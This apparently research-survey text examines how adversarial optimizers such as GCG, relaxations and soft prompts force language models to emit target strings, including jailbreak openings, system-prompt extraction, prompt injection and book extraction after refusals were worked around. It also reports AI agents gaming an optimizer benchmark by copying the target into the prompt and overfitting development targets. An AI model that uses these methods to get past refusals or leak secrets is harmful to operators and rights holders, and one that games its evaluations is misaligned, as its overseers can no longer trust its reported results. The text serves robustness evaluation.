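In one of the failures in *Talking Nonsense*, the target was a 13-word sentence about an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna-7B reproduced the first ten words and then named a different band. This output scores zero on exact match but would score about three quarters on a measure based on overlap.

The more sensible choice depends on the purpose. For a jailbreak that needs only an agreeable opening, getting 10 of 13 words right may be enough. For a web address or a bank account number, one wrong character usually makes the output useless.

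To measure overlap with the target, Geiping and colleagues sample 50 replies to each prompt, calculate how much of the target appears in each reply as a continuous piece of text, and call the average the attack success rate. A rate of 50% could mean that half of the replies contain the whole target, or that every reply contains half of it and none contains all of it.

In their "numbers test", the target is a 15-digit sequence that LLaMA-2-7B-chat would practically never give as a reply, because it was trained to open with a polite acceptance or refusal. With 256 optimized tokens in the prompt, all made of ordinary ASCII characters, the model returned the sequence every time, which removes the ambiguity. The success rate was still 100% when the optimizer was limited to tokens without letters or to tokens from non-Latin scripts, but it fell to 31% with single-character tokens.

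The 256 tokens were not a minimum, so Geiping and colleagues tested how many are needed by varying the lengths of the prompt and the target and recording the success rate for each combination. They then found the shortest prompt that reached a given success rate at each target length. The results broadly fit their expectation that the required prompt length would grow in proportion to the target length, but may also show that the prompt has to grow faster. If so, the longest text anyone could force within a model's context window would be shorter than proportional growth implies.

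They present this as tentative, because the optimizer's randomness makes the grid noisy and a better optimizer might change its shape. Another reason for doubt is that a longer prompt gives the optimizer more positions to fill, so unless the number of steps also grows, the search becomes less thorough as the target gets harder. In the soft-prompt experiments by Meyer and colleagues, where the search is much easier, the two lengths did grow in proportion, so the faster growth in the grid could come from the search rather than the model.

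### Comparing models with different vocabularies

Prompt length, target length and loss per token all depend on what counts as a token. Falcon's vocabulary is about twice as large as Llama's, so Bhargava and colleagues caution against comparing their results for the two models directly.

For random targets, we can convert tokens to bits. Picking one token at random from a vocabulary of |V| tokens takes log₂|V| bits of information:

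- LLaMA-2, with 32,000 tokens: 15.0 bits per token, or 150 bits for a ten-token target
- Falcon, with 65,536 tokens: 16 bits per token, or 160 bits
- a model with 256,000 tokens: 18.0 bits per token, or 180 bits

A target of ten random tokens therefore contains 20% more information for the last model than for LLaMA-2. To match that, an experimenter would use a twelve-token target for LLaMA-2. The suffix needs the same correction, since its tokens also carry more information when the vocabulary is larger.

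Dividing a loss by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits, so a loss of 4 per token is 5.8 bits. On LLaMA-2, blind guessing gives a loss of 15.0 bits per token, so the prompt has removed 9.2 bits of uncertainty, or 61%. On the model with a 256,000-token vocabulary, it has removed 12.2 of 18.0 bits, or 68%. The same loss therefore reflects more control over the model with the larger vocabulary.

Loss per token is hard to compare across models on ordinary text because they split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Suppose one model splits a 60-character sentence into 12 tokens and another splits it into 15. If the total loss is 6 nats for both, each model produces the sentence with a probability of 0.25%, but the loss per token is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.14 bits per character for both.

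Counting bits also shows that the numbers test is comparatively easy. Fifteen random digits contain only 50 bits, a third as many as ten random LLaMA-2 tokens. The 256 prompt tokens, chosen from 25,420 permitted ones, can carry about 3,700 bits, or 75 for every bit of the target. In *Claudini*, the prompt can carry only 1.5 bits for every bit of the target. Cherepanova and Zou gave the optimizer a much harder task, forcing random strings with 20-token prompts, so their success rate of under 3% does not contradict the perfect score in the numbers test.

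Even with the conversion, there may be no target that is equally arbitrary for two models. If we make a string from tokens drawn at random from one model's vocabulary, the other model's tokenizer will split it into different tokens, and these will not be a random selection from its own vocabulary.

### Sampling instead of searching

All the measures so far depend on an optimizer. Cheng and colleagues sample prompts instead, and can calculate how many they need.

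They divide the range of an attribute, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, into N bins. Then they choose a probability p and ignore any bin that the outputs fall into less often than that. A bin with a probability of at least p escapes one sample with a probability of at most 1 − p, and escapes m independent samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of the N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, they need

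m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

samples, and in any case at least N. With 100 bins and both p and δ at 0.05, 149 samples are enough. The formula contains nothing about the model, so it also works for models whose weights are secret. It does get expensive when p is small. In an example about toxicity, with eight bins and p = 0.001, the paper asks for 2,204 samples, but its own formula gives 5,073.

This procedure covers a single starting point. To estimate what can be reached from nearly all starting points, Cheng and colleagues repeat it for many randomly chosen conversation openings and keep only the bins they reached from every one.

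They used this to test whether three small models from 2025 could write at any requested level of formality, with feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. In a separate check on Gemma3-4B, the formula required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough, so the guarantee is moderately conservative.

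The method needs at least as many samples as bins, so it is impractical to give every exact string its own bin. For ten-token outputs from LLaMA-2, that would take about 10⁴⁵ bins. Cheng and colleagues recommend coarser bins, for example just "safe" and "unsafe". We could likewise use one bin for the target and one for everything else. We would then need about 3.7 million samples to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the target appears at a rate of one in a million or higher.

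That might reassure an operator whose users write ordinary prompts, but it gives very little assurance against an attacker. There are more than 10⁶⁷ possible prompts of 15 LLaMA-2 tokens. Even if 10²⁰ of them forced the target, someone drawing prompts at random would find one less than once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. An optimizer instead uses the model's gradients to move towards the prompts that work, so their rarity is much less of an obstacle. In the numbers test, a sample of normal conversations would almost certainly have put the 15-digit sequence outside the reachable set. The guarantee would have been correct even though the 256-token prompt worked every time.

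Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as a possible future use of their method. For instance, one could run an optimizer many times from random starting points and treat the prompts it finds as the sample. The guarantee would cover what this optimizer typically achieves with this budget, but not what a better optimizer could achieve.

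## How the result depends on the search algorithm

When an optimizer forces a target output, the resources it used set an upper limit on the difficulty of forcing that target. The true difficulty could lie anywhere below that limit. A failed search proves very little, because a better optimizer might have succeeded with the same resources. A better optimizer also lowers the limit without any change to the model.

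### Searches that miss known solutions

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make chat models produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens. Each search could add up to 30 tokens to the prompt. With the added tokens after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 61% of attempts on a version of LLaMA (2023) that could chat but had no safety training, and in 8% on Vicuna (2023), which its developers had fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. With the added tokens before the question, ARCA's success rates were 2% for LLaMA and 6% for Vicuna. GBDA had a lower success rate than ARCA in every case.

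Either Vicuna resists such inputs, or the optimizers were too weak to find them. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions on GPT-2 (2019). They took pieces of text that nearly always have the same next token, such as "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". Then they put up to a million token sequences in front of each piece and recorded what GPT-2 produced. An unusual sequence occasionally led to a different token, such as a closing bracket when the sequence had opened one. For each test case, they chose as the target an output that only about one sequence in a million produced.

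ARCA found a working input in 11.1% of these cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. Random guessing could have done better. If one sequence in a million works, a million random tries will find one about 63% of the time, and GPT-2 is small enough that a million tries take little compute. The low success rates on Vicuna are therefore poor evidence that Vicuna is robust.

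Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimizer could make safety-trained models produce harmful text. About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an optimizer called GCG and used it to try to force 100 harmful strings from Vicuna. GCG produced an exact match for 88 of the strings. An older optimizer, AutoPrompt, matched 25, and two others, PEZ and GBDA, matched none. Someone who had only GBDA would have concluded that none of these strings could be forced.

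### How gradient-guided token search works

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts from an arbitrary suffix and replaces one token at a time. With a 20-token suffix and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible replacements, far too many to try at every step. GCG therefore uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each replacement would raise or lower the loss.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It picks a few hundred replacements from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this from the new suffix, usually for several hundred steps.

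AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, but at each step it chooses one position and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found GCG far better even when both optimizers tried the same number of candidates per step, although they describe the difference between the algorithms as seemingly minor.

It is less clear how much the gradient contributes. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 optimizers on Qwen3-8B (2025), Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Gemma-3-12B (2025) and Gemma-4-26B (2026). Each optimizer had 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to make the model open its reply to a harmful request with an agreeable sentence, and the optimizers were ranked on every run by the lowest loss they reached. The best one, a GCG variant called PAL, had an average rank of about 3, and GCG about 4.5. *TROPT* also tested a version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. Its average rank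 was about 5, not significantly worse than GCG's.

Trying many small changes and keeping the best one therefore seems to account for much of the search's success, at least when the target is an agreeable opening. Gradients may matter more for random targets. In the *Claudini* comparison, all four methods that don't use gradients have average losses above 10 per token across five models, compared with 4.4 for GCG. These methods also differ from GCG in other ways, so gradients may not explain the whole gap.

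### Continuous relaxations and soft prompts

A continuous relaxation lets each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens during the search, say 60% of one and 40% of another. The model receives the weighted average of their vectors. The loss then changes smoothly with the percentages, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust all positions at once. But the final suffix must have a single token at each position, and the solution often stops working after the mixtures are replaced.

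*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that uses an optimized input vector. Replacing the vector with the nearest real tokens sharply increased the loss, because the distance to those tokens was larger than the error the solution could tolerate. The loss also stayed high at every other point on a path of interpolated vectors, so the failure wasn't limited to one solution.

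Soft prompts avoid this problem because they never have to become tokens. Similarly, a model that accepts images converts them into vectors and passes these to the language model alongside the text. Carlini and colleagues optimized images to make three such models from 2023 produce toxic phrases, and succeeded in 100% of attempts within 500 gradient steps. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, uses Vicuna as its language model, and the text searches on Vicuna had succeeded in at most 8% of attempts.

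Smoothness is one reason soft prompts are easier. Another is that a soft prompt may exist for a target that no text of the same length can force, as Meyer and colleagues' thresholds suggest. Carlini and colleagues cite models' vulnerability to adversarial images as evidence for their conjecture about text, but this evidence can only be suggestive.

Soft prompts can in principle provide a lower bound on the loss that any text prompt can reach. Every sequence of real tokens is also a soft prompt, so the best soft prompt has a loss no higher than that of the best text prompt. But soft prompts usually force short targets almost perfectly, so this bound is too close to zero to be useful.

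Relaxations can also take many more steps than GCG with the same compute. *Claudini* counts computing a gradient as three times as many operations as computing a loss. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 25 tokens of text, 10¹⁷ operations are therefore enough for about 560 GCG steps with 512 candidates each, or for about 95,000 gradients. A relaxation can use each gradient to adjust the whole suffix. Even if it splits the gradients among a dozen parallel attempts, each attempt gets thousands of steps.

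### Old optimizers, tuned optimizers and new ones

The library behind *Claudini* contains 33 optimizers published between 2019 and 2026: 21 change real tokens directly, eight are relaxations and four use no gradients. Panfilov and colleagues removed jailbreak-specific components, such as penalties for refusals, and gave every optimizer the same random targets, suffix length and compute budget.

An optimizer's published settings, such as the number of candidates per step, may not suit a new task. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used a tuning program, Optuna, to try 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 methods, and evaluated the 12 best methods on new targets. On Qwen-2.5-7B (2024), tuning reduced GCG's loss from 7.62 to 5.32. The best tuned method was I-GCG, a GCG variant from 2024, whose loss fell from 4.04 to 2.24. The other ten had losses between 2.47 and 9.12 after tuning, and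 three did slightly worse than with their original settings.

Then AI agents wrote new optimizers. An agent could read the code of the old methods and run an evaluation script. In each round it wrote an optimizer, tested it, and used the result to decide what to try next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 124 versions in this way. The most successful ones build on ADC, a relaxation from 2024 that starts with broad mixtures and narrows them as the model gets more of the target right. Claude combined it with a method for rescaling gradients inside the model and changed several settings. The best version on Qwen-2.5-7B, claude_v82, reached a loss of 0.27 on new targets. (A separate comparison in the paper gives 0.26.)

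A loss of 2.24 per token gives a ten-token target a probability of one in five billion, while a loss of 0.27 gives it a probability of one in fifteen. The pseudocode for the new optimizers divides the loss by the number of target tokens, which confirms that these figures are averages.

The result also depended on which agent designed the search algorithm. Kimi K2.6 independently found the same combination as Claude and reached a loss of 0.24. GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, excluding a version that copied the target into its starting suffix, and GLM-5.1 reached only 3.64. Losses were often lower on the targets the agents used during development than on new ones. GPT-5.5's optimizer had a loss of 1.06 on the development targets, about half its loss on new targets. In a run on another model, Claude began searching for lucky random starting points and reusing its best earlier suffix, which lowered the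 development loss but didn't help on new targets.

Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new ideas in the agents' algorithms, which mostly recombined and retuned published methods. They therefore regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. Two agents did converge on one algorithm, but they had read the same library, so this is weak evidence that they were close to the best possible loss, and the loss of 0.27 could easily fall further.

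### Does the score belong to the model?

If forcing difficulty were a property of the model, a better optimizer would lower all the losses but leave the models in roughly the same order. *Claudini* reports losses on new random targets for five models:

| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | ADC | claude_v82 | Lowest of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 8.62 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
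| Gemma-7B (2024) | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 4.25 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 6.63 | 4.49 | 3.05 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 2.57 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B (2024) | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 0.27 |

Qwen-2.5-7B is the hardest of the five models to force with GCG but the easiest with claude_v82, while Llama-2-7B goes from the middle of the ranking to the hardest. The rank correlation between the two algorithms' results is −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The models' different vocabulary sizes don't explain this, because dividing each loss by the loss from blind guessing doesn't change either ranking.

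A correlation of −0.2 across five models is weak evidence by itself. Random rankings of five models have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5, so −0.2 is compatible with no relationship and even with a moderate positive one. The correlation also depends on which new optimizer we pick. Another of Claude's versions, claude_v53, ties with claude_v82 for the lowest average loss, and its ranking has a correlation of +0.5 with GCG's.

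Qwen's loss is 3.5 higher than Llama-2's with GCG but 4.2 lower with claude_v82. Loss varies a lot between individual targets, with standard deviations of up to 2.2, but both gaps are nearly twice the larger standard deviation for the pair, and averages vary less than individual results. This reversal is therefore less likely to be noise than smaller differences are. The difference between Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B under claude_v82, for example, could well be noise.

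The difference between relaxations and token searches does not seem to fully explain why the model rankings differ. In the ADC column, Qwen is also the hardest model for unmodified ADC, whose ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with GCG's. Qwen moved to the other end of the ranking only after an agent spent a long run improving ADC, measuring its progress on Qwen. The agents also used Llama-2 and Gemma-7B during development, but claude_v82 does worse than plain GCG on Llama-2. On Gemma-2-2B, it does worse than the unmodified ADC it came from.

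Qwen's low score partly reflects how much work went into attacking it. But the optimizer claude_v82 also beat the best tuned method on Llama-3-8B, which nobody used during development, lowering the loss from 2.01 to 0.77.

Tuning alone can also change which model appears harder to force. Optuna's settings for ADC reduced the loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models, including Llama-2, where it rose from 6.63 to 10.89. Llama-2 therefore appears much harder to force than Qwen with tuned ADC, but easier with the original settings.

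Some comparisons between models give the same ranking across optimizers. Each of the 33 old optimizers reached a lower loss on Gemma-2-2B than on Gemma-7B, although optimizers get more attempts on the smaller model within the same compute budget. Llama-3-8B has a lower loss than Gemma-7B in every column of the table. A difference that appears with several quite different optimizers is more likely to be a property of the models. But even for these pairs, the size of the difference depends on the optimizer. The loss on Gemma-7B is about three times that on Llama-3-8B with claude_v82, but only 1.4 times with GCG.

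### Optimizers are easier to rank than models

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the ranking of their 14 optimizers changes little with the compute budget unless the budget is very small. The ranking at a third of the full budget correlated at 0.98 with the final ranking, and the ranking at a tenth correlated at 0.91, but at a thirtieth the correlation fell to 0.58. Optimizers that build the suffix token by token looked better on small budgets because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. The wrong optimizer can therefore rank first if each one runs for only a few minutes.

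A stable ranking only covers the methods it includes. PEZ and GBDA, the two relaxations in this comparison, trailed most of the others, and they also did badly in *Claudini*, with average losses above 11. ADC, another relaxation, wasn't among the 14 methods compared. In *Claudini*, its average loss with the original settings was almost the same as GCG's, and the best new optimizers all descend from it. AutoPrompt and GCG had already shown that a small change to an algorithm can matter a great deal, so a poor result for one relaxation is weak evidence against using others for text.

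If difficulty is measured in minutes, the result also depends on the quality of the software. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG on Gemma-3-12B with the same settings and number of steps. The losses were about the same, but one implementation took 60 minutes on average and the other took 149.

### Comparing models more fairly

The last column of the table takes the lowest loss that any method reached on each model. This gives the tightest available limit, and by this measure Llama-2-7B is the hardest of the five to force. But a model will tend to get a lower score if people have tried more optimizers on it or tuned them more carefully. A fair comparison would require the same effort on each model, with an agent developing and tuning optimizers separately for each. A research group could afford this, since the agents in *Claudini* ran on subscriptions that cost between $20 and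 $200, plus five A100 GPUs per run.

Some researchers already adapt the optimizer to the system they are testing. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent improve the best *Claudini* attack against their own defence over 50 rounds before measuring how much compute the attack needs. *Claudini* argues that this kind of adaptation should be the minimum for any claim that a defence works.

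Using equal search effort makes models comparable, but we still don't know how far the scores are from the true difficulty. Llama-2's lowest loss, 3.05, means that even the best search failed badly on typical targets. A shortage of suffixes doesn't explain the failure, because there are about 3 × 10²² possible 15-token suffixes for every ten-token target. But if most suffixes lead to ordinary replies, there may be many random targets that no suffix can produce. We can't tell from the table whether Llama-2 resists forcing or whether nobody has found the right optimizer for it.

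The method of Carlini and colleagues could help show whether a failure comes from the optimizer or the model. A researcher could give Llama-2 a random 15-token suffix, record the first ten tokens of its reply, and ask an optimizer to force exactly those tokens. At least one suffix is known to produce them, so any failure would be the optimizer's. If the optimizer failed often, its failures on random targets would be weak evidence about the model. If it usually succeeded, those failures would be stronger evidence that the model resists random targets. They would still not be conclusive, because replies to random suffixes probably look more like ordinary text than random targets do and may be easier to force.

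## What a forced string shows: copying, memory or coercion

When a search succeeds, the model may have printed the target string for one of several reasons. The input may contain the string, so that the model only has to copy it. The weights may store the string because it appeared in the training data, perhaps many times. Or the optimizer may have coerced the model, meaning that it found a strange input that makes the model print a string that is neither in the input nor stored in the weights.

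Researchers who force random strings want to measure coercion. Users rely on models to copy text on request, and memory is a problem for privacy and copyright even in a model that is hard to control in other ways.

Counting information helps to tell these cases apart. Ten random LLaMA-2 tokens contain 150 bits, which the model can get only from its input or its weights. The weights don't store a newly drawn random string, so the input must contain all 150 bits, either as a plain copy or in a form no reader would recognise. If a model prints a long text after reading an input with far fewer bits, the weights supplied the rest.

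### When the input contains the target

Asking a model to repeat a string is the cheapest way to force it, and it needs no gradients.

GPT-5.5 used a version of this in *Claudini* when it started the search from a suffix that already contained the target. It found this shortcut within eight attempts. The shortcut reached a loss of 0.04, which gives a whole target a probability of about two thirds, compared with 7% for the best optimizer that Claude designed. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut because it didn't reflect better searching.

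The shortcut optimizer did worse in the prompt injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B (2025), where the model has to print one fixed word. It succeeded less often than the best older method, which reached 82% after tuning. GPT-5.5's best optimizer without the shortcut succeeded in 92% of cases, even though it was far worse at forcing random strings, with a loss of 2.10, about fifty times the shortcut optimizer's.

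A likely reason is that the random-target test has no competing instruction. The suffix is the model's only input, so the model has nothing to respond to except the string in it. In the injection test, the user has asked for something else, and Meta-SecAlign has been trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The suffix can easily spell out the word, but it must also override the user's request, which is the hard part. The shortcut optimizer may also search poorly in general, since GPT-5.5 had little to gain from improving the search once the loss was close to zero.

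Optimization can also produce strings that make the model copy, even when nobody planned it. Geiping and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7b-chat (2023) play a car dealer's chatbot that was told never to give refunds. They then optimized 64 tokens to make it promise a refund and ask for bank details, which worked every time. The optimized strings were full of misspelled and scrambled pieces of the target reply. When they allowed only tokens without letters, so that the string couldn't spell out the reply, the success rate fell to about 10%.

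The restriction also cut the number of available tokens from 25,420 to 1,582, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. It didn't hurt another of the paper's attacks, which makes the model repeat its system prompt and so doesn't have to spell anything out. That attack succeeded 80% of the time without letters and around 70% with ordinary characters. Each figure comes from one optimized string, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, some of what looks like coercion is probably the model copying a garbled version of the target from the prompt.

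### What it costs to rule out copying

The simplest way to keep the prompt from containing a complete copy of the target is to require a prompt shorter than the target. If targets are random, nearly every one then becomes impossible to force, because there are far fewer prompts than targets. The rule works for text that the model can partly predict or remember, but then the test mainly measures prediction and memory.

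Another option is to ban the target's tokens from the input. Removing ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 barely shrinks the optimizer's search space, by about a hundredth of a bit for a 15-token suffix. But the optimizer can still spell the same words with smaller tokens, or use other capitalisations or translations. In one test by Geiping and colleagues, an optimizer limited to non-Latin tokens made LLaMA-2-7b-chat print an English obscenity, using a string that includes what looks like a phonetic spelling of it, mostly in Cyrillic.

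Real attackers also face no such ban. Someone who hides text in a web page can write out the exact link they want the assistant to show. A forcing score computed under the ban would make this attack look harder than it is.

Random targets rule out memory but not copying, as GPT-5.5 showed. They also move the test away from ordinary language, the kind of output most attackers want.

Researchers may do better to allow copying and measure it. They could report what share of the target's tokens appears in the final suffix, and compare the optimizer's loss with the loss after a plain request to repeat the string. The search has added nothing if the plain request gives a loss at least as low.

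### When the weights store the target

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turn the length rule into a definition of memory. They take a text from the training data and look for the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly this text under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = (tokens in the target) / (tokens in the shortest prompt)

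In these experiments, a sentence counts as memorised if it has more tokens than the shortest prompt that produces it, which gives a ratio above one. If a 24-token sentence has a shortest prompt of six tokens, the ratio is 4, and the prompt is too short to contain the sentence. If the shortest prompt has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8, and the prompt may contain the whole sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000, six-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁸¹ of all 24-token strings, so finding one that produces a given sentence is strong evidence that the weights favour that sentence.

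Older definitions of memory have trouble at both ends. If any prompt that produces the text counts, then a request to repeat it makes every text "memorised". If the model has to continue the text from its opening words, a developer can hide memory by telling the model to refuse. Schwarzschild and colleagues show this with Llama-2-7b-chat and a famous quotation. After a request for a famous quote, two optimized tokens were enough to produce this one. A system prompt that forbade famous quotes made the model refuse the plain request, but nearly the same number of optimized tokens still produced the quotation. (The count leaves out the request itself, which also helps to narrow down the answer.)

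They found something similar after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They taught Phi-1.5 (2023) facts about 200 invented authors and then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, it couldn't complete any of the answers it was supposed to forget, but a considerable share of them still had a compression ratio above one.

The definition needs controls, because a clever optimizer might find short prompts for anything. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Pythia models (2023) on four kinds of text:

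- 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens: none had a ratio above one.
- Sentences from Associated Press articles of November 2023, which are newer than the models: none did.
- Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data: some did, mostly ones that appear in many places online.
- Famous quotations: almost half did on Pythia-1.4B.

The random strings are a weaker control than they seem. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are only enough shorter prompts to produce at most about one in 50,000 strings of a given length. The chance that any of the 100 random strings could be compressed was therefore at most about one in 500, whatever the model had learned and however good the optimizer was. The news sentences are a more informative control, because a model that is good at predicting English might have compressed them without having seen them.

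A high ratio can also reflect a skill. A short instruction to count to 1,000 produces thousands of tokens, but this doesn't show that the model has memorised that particular list. Schwarzschild and colleagues place such cases in a grey area outside their main concern, creative work.

A low ratio is weaker evidence than a high one because the search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one but not lower. The search starts with a five-token prompt and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. After a success it tries one token fewer, and after a failure it adds five tokens and allows more steps. With random search in place of GCG, the ratios were slightly lower, but the four kinds of text still differed in the same way.

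If the targets in a forcing test are ordinary sentences, a model may look easy to control because it has memorized some of them. Two models could then get different scores because their training data differ, even if an outsider can steer both equally well.

### Soft prompts can produce almost any text

Some researchers have used soft prompts to check whether a model has unlearned something. They reason that if a soft prompt brings back the text, the knowledge must still be there.

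Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this reasoning on Llama-2-7b-chat (2023) and Llama-3-8b-instruct (2024). Using the same dataset of invented authors, they compared three kinds of model: the original, which had not been trained on the dataset; a copy trained on it; and versions of that copy made to forget some of the authors by one of seven methods. For each answer, they started with a small number of soft tokens and doubled it whenever the search failed.

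| Average number of soft tokens needed | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then made to forget | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With 10,000 steps per search instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

The measure can only take values like 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its standard deviations are as large as the averages, so it could easily miss a small effect of unlearning. It also fails to distinguish the trained model from the original, even though only the trained model has learned the facts. It therefore can't show that knowledge survived unlearning.

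Chen and colleagues then forced strings of random characters. They mention random tokens in their introduction, but the experiment used characters. A single soft token produced strings of more than 150 characters, and ten soft tokens produced more than 400. Some searches had to be restarted with a different random seed, but no string needed more than ten restarts. A string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits. One soft token in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits if each number takes 16, which is far more than the string needs.

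Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. With one optimized vector, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from old books, which were probably in its training data, and just as many from fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, too late for the model to have seen it. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

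They also measured how far the vector reduced the total loss on each text, in bits:

- books: about 4,870 bits
- new fan fiction: about 4,770 bits
- random words: about 4,540 bits

The vector supplied roughly the same amount of information each time. It could force longer passages of ordinary prose because the model can predict much of that text by itself. The model had probably seen the books, but this gave no measurable advantage. So even the length of text that a soft prompt can force tells us little about what the model has memorized. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also reports that models with at least 8 billion parameters can rebuild arbitrary text from one learned vector.

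The figure of 1,568 tokens needs correcting because Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly when given the true preceding text. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model generate from its own output. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy for 1,568-token texts fell from 99.96% to 40%, and the spread suggests that some texts came out nearly whole and others hardly at all. In another test, on Llama-3.2-1B (2024), accuracy fell from 99% to 0.2%. The few errors the model made when given the true text were mostly in the first two tokens, and when it generated from its own output, it continued with different text after a wrong start.

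To get exact results, Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the target one token at a time and continued only while the model reproduced everything so far. One vector then produced 1,438 tokens on average on Llama-3.1-8B without errors, so the main finding still holds after the correction.

They also tested whether the model could use a text stored this way. Putting the vector before multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of several models, even with the original text still in the prompt. When the models had to write out their answers, performance collapsed almost entirely. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that perfect reconstruction can come from "brittle steering". This is a fairly pure case of coercion, in which the vector makes the model recite a text and interferes with nearly everything else.

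### Forced text as evidence in court

Soft prompts also matter in copyright disputes, where someone may present a reproduced passage as proof that a model trained on it. Jiang and Haghtalab warn against this inference when the inputs are unusual. They made GPT-2 (2019) output newspaper sentences, one of them 37 words long, that were too recent to be in its training data. Their theorem implies that suitable input vectors exist for any other sentence too.

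This warning applies most directly to soft prompts. A text prompt of a few tokens is too short to encode 37 words, but a long optimized one might encode much of the passage itself. Anyone who presents a forced passage as evidence that the model was trained on it should report the prompt's length and apply the same procedure to similar passages the model can't have seen.

### Secrets in the hidden context

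Copying is harmless when the attacker supplied the text, but it can reveal a secret when the developer did. Geiping and colleagues looked for a single attack input that would make a chat model repeat whatever system prompt it had.

The target in this experiment changed with the context, whereas most forcing experiments keep the same target throughout the search. Each step used a batch of 16 system prompts drawn from a collection, and each prompt was both the context and the target output. The optimizer looked for tokens that lowered the average loss over the batch. A string that contained one particular system prompt would have failed on the others, so the search favoured strings that act as a general instruction to repeat.

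The best string recovered an average of 90% of the text of system prompts that the optimizer hadn't used, measured over 50 replies from LLaMA-2-7b-chat. Another version also made the model write a command to email the system prompt to the attacker, and this succeeded 55% of the time. Other strings scored 62% on LLaMA-2-13b-chat and 40% on Vicuna-13b-1.5 (2023). The recovery rates measure overlap with the system prompt, not complete matches.

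An attacker can develop a string that makes a model reveal its system prompt by testing it on prompts whose text is known, then use it on a secret one. The secret text is already in the model's context, so the attack only has to trigger copying, whereas in a random-target test the input has to specify every token of the output. A model could therefore resist random targets and still reveal its system prompt.

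### Extracting training data

When the secret is in the model's weights, an attacker can't use token forcing because they have no target string. They can only ask for the text indirectly and judge whether the reply looks memorized.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, typically the first sentence or two, and told it to continue the text word for word. If the reply matched enough of the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book.

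Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so Ahmed and colleagues tried many random variations of the instruction until one worked. For the first Harry Potter novel, they got these results:

| Model (2025) | Variations of the instruction tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
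| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because each model ran with different settings and the table shows its best run. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, two of which were still under copyright.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't know what data the companies had trained their models on, so they had to infer memorization from the output. They counted only passages with at least 100 matching words in the right order, allowing small gaps. Earlier researchers had accepted exact matches of about 38 words as strong evidence.

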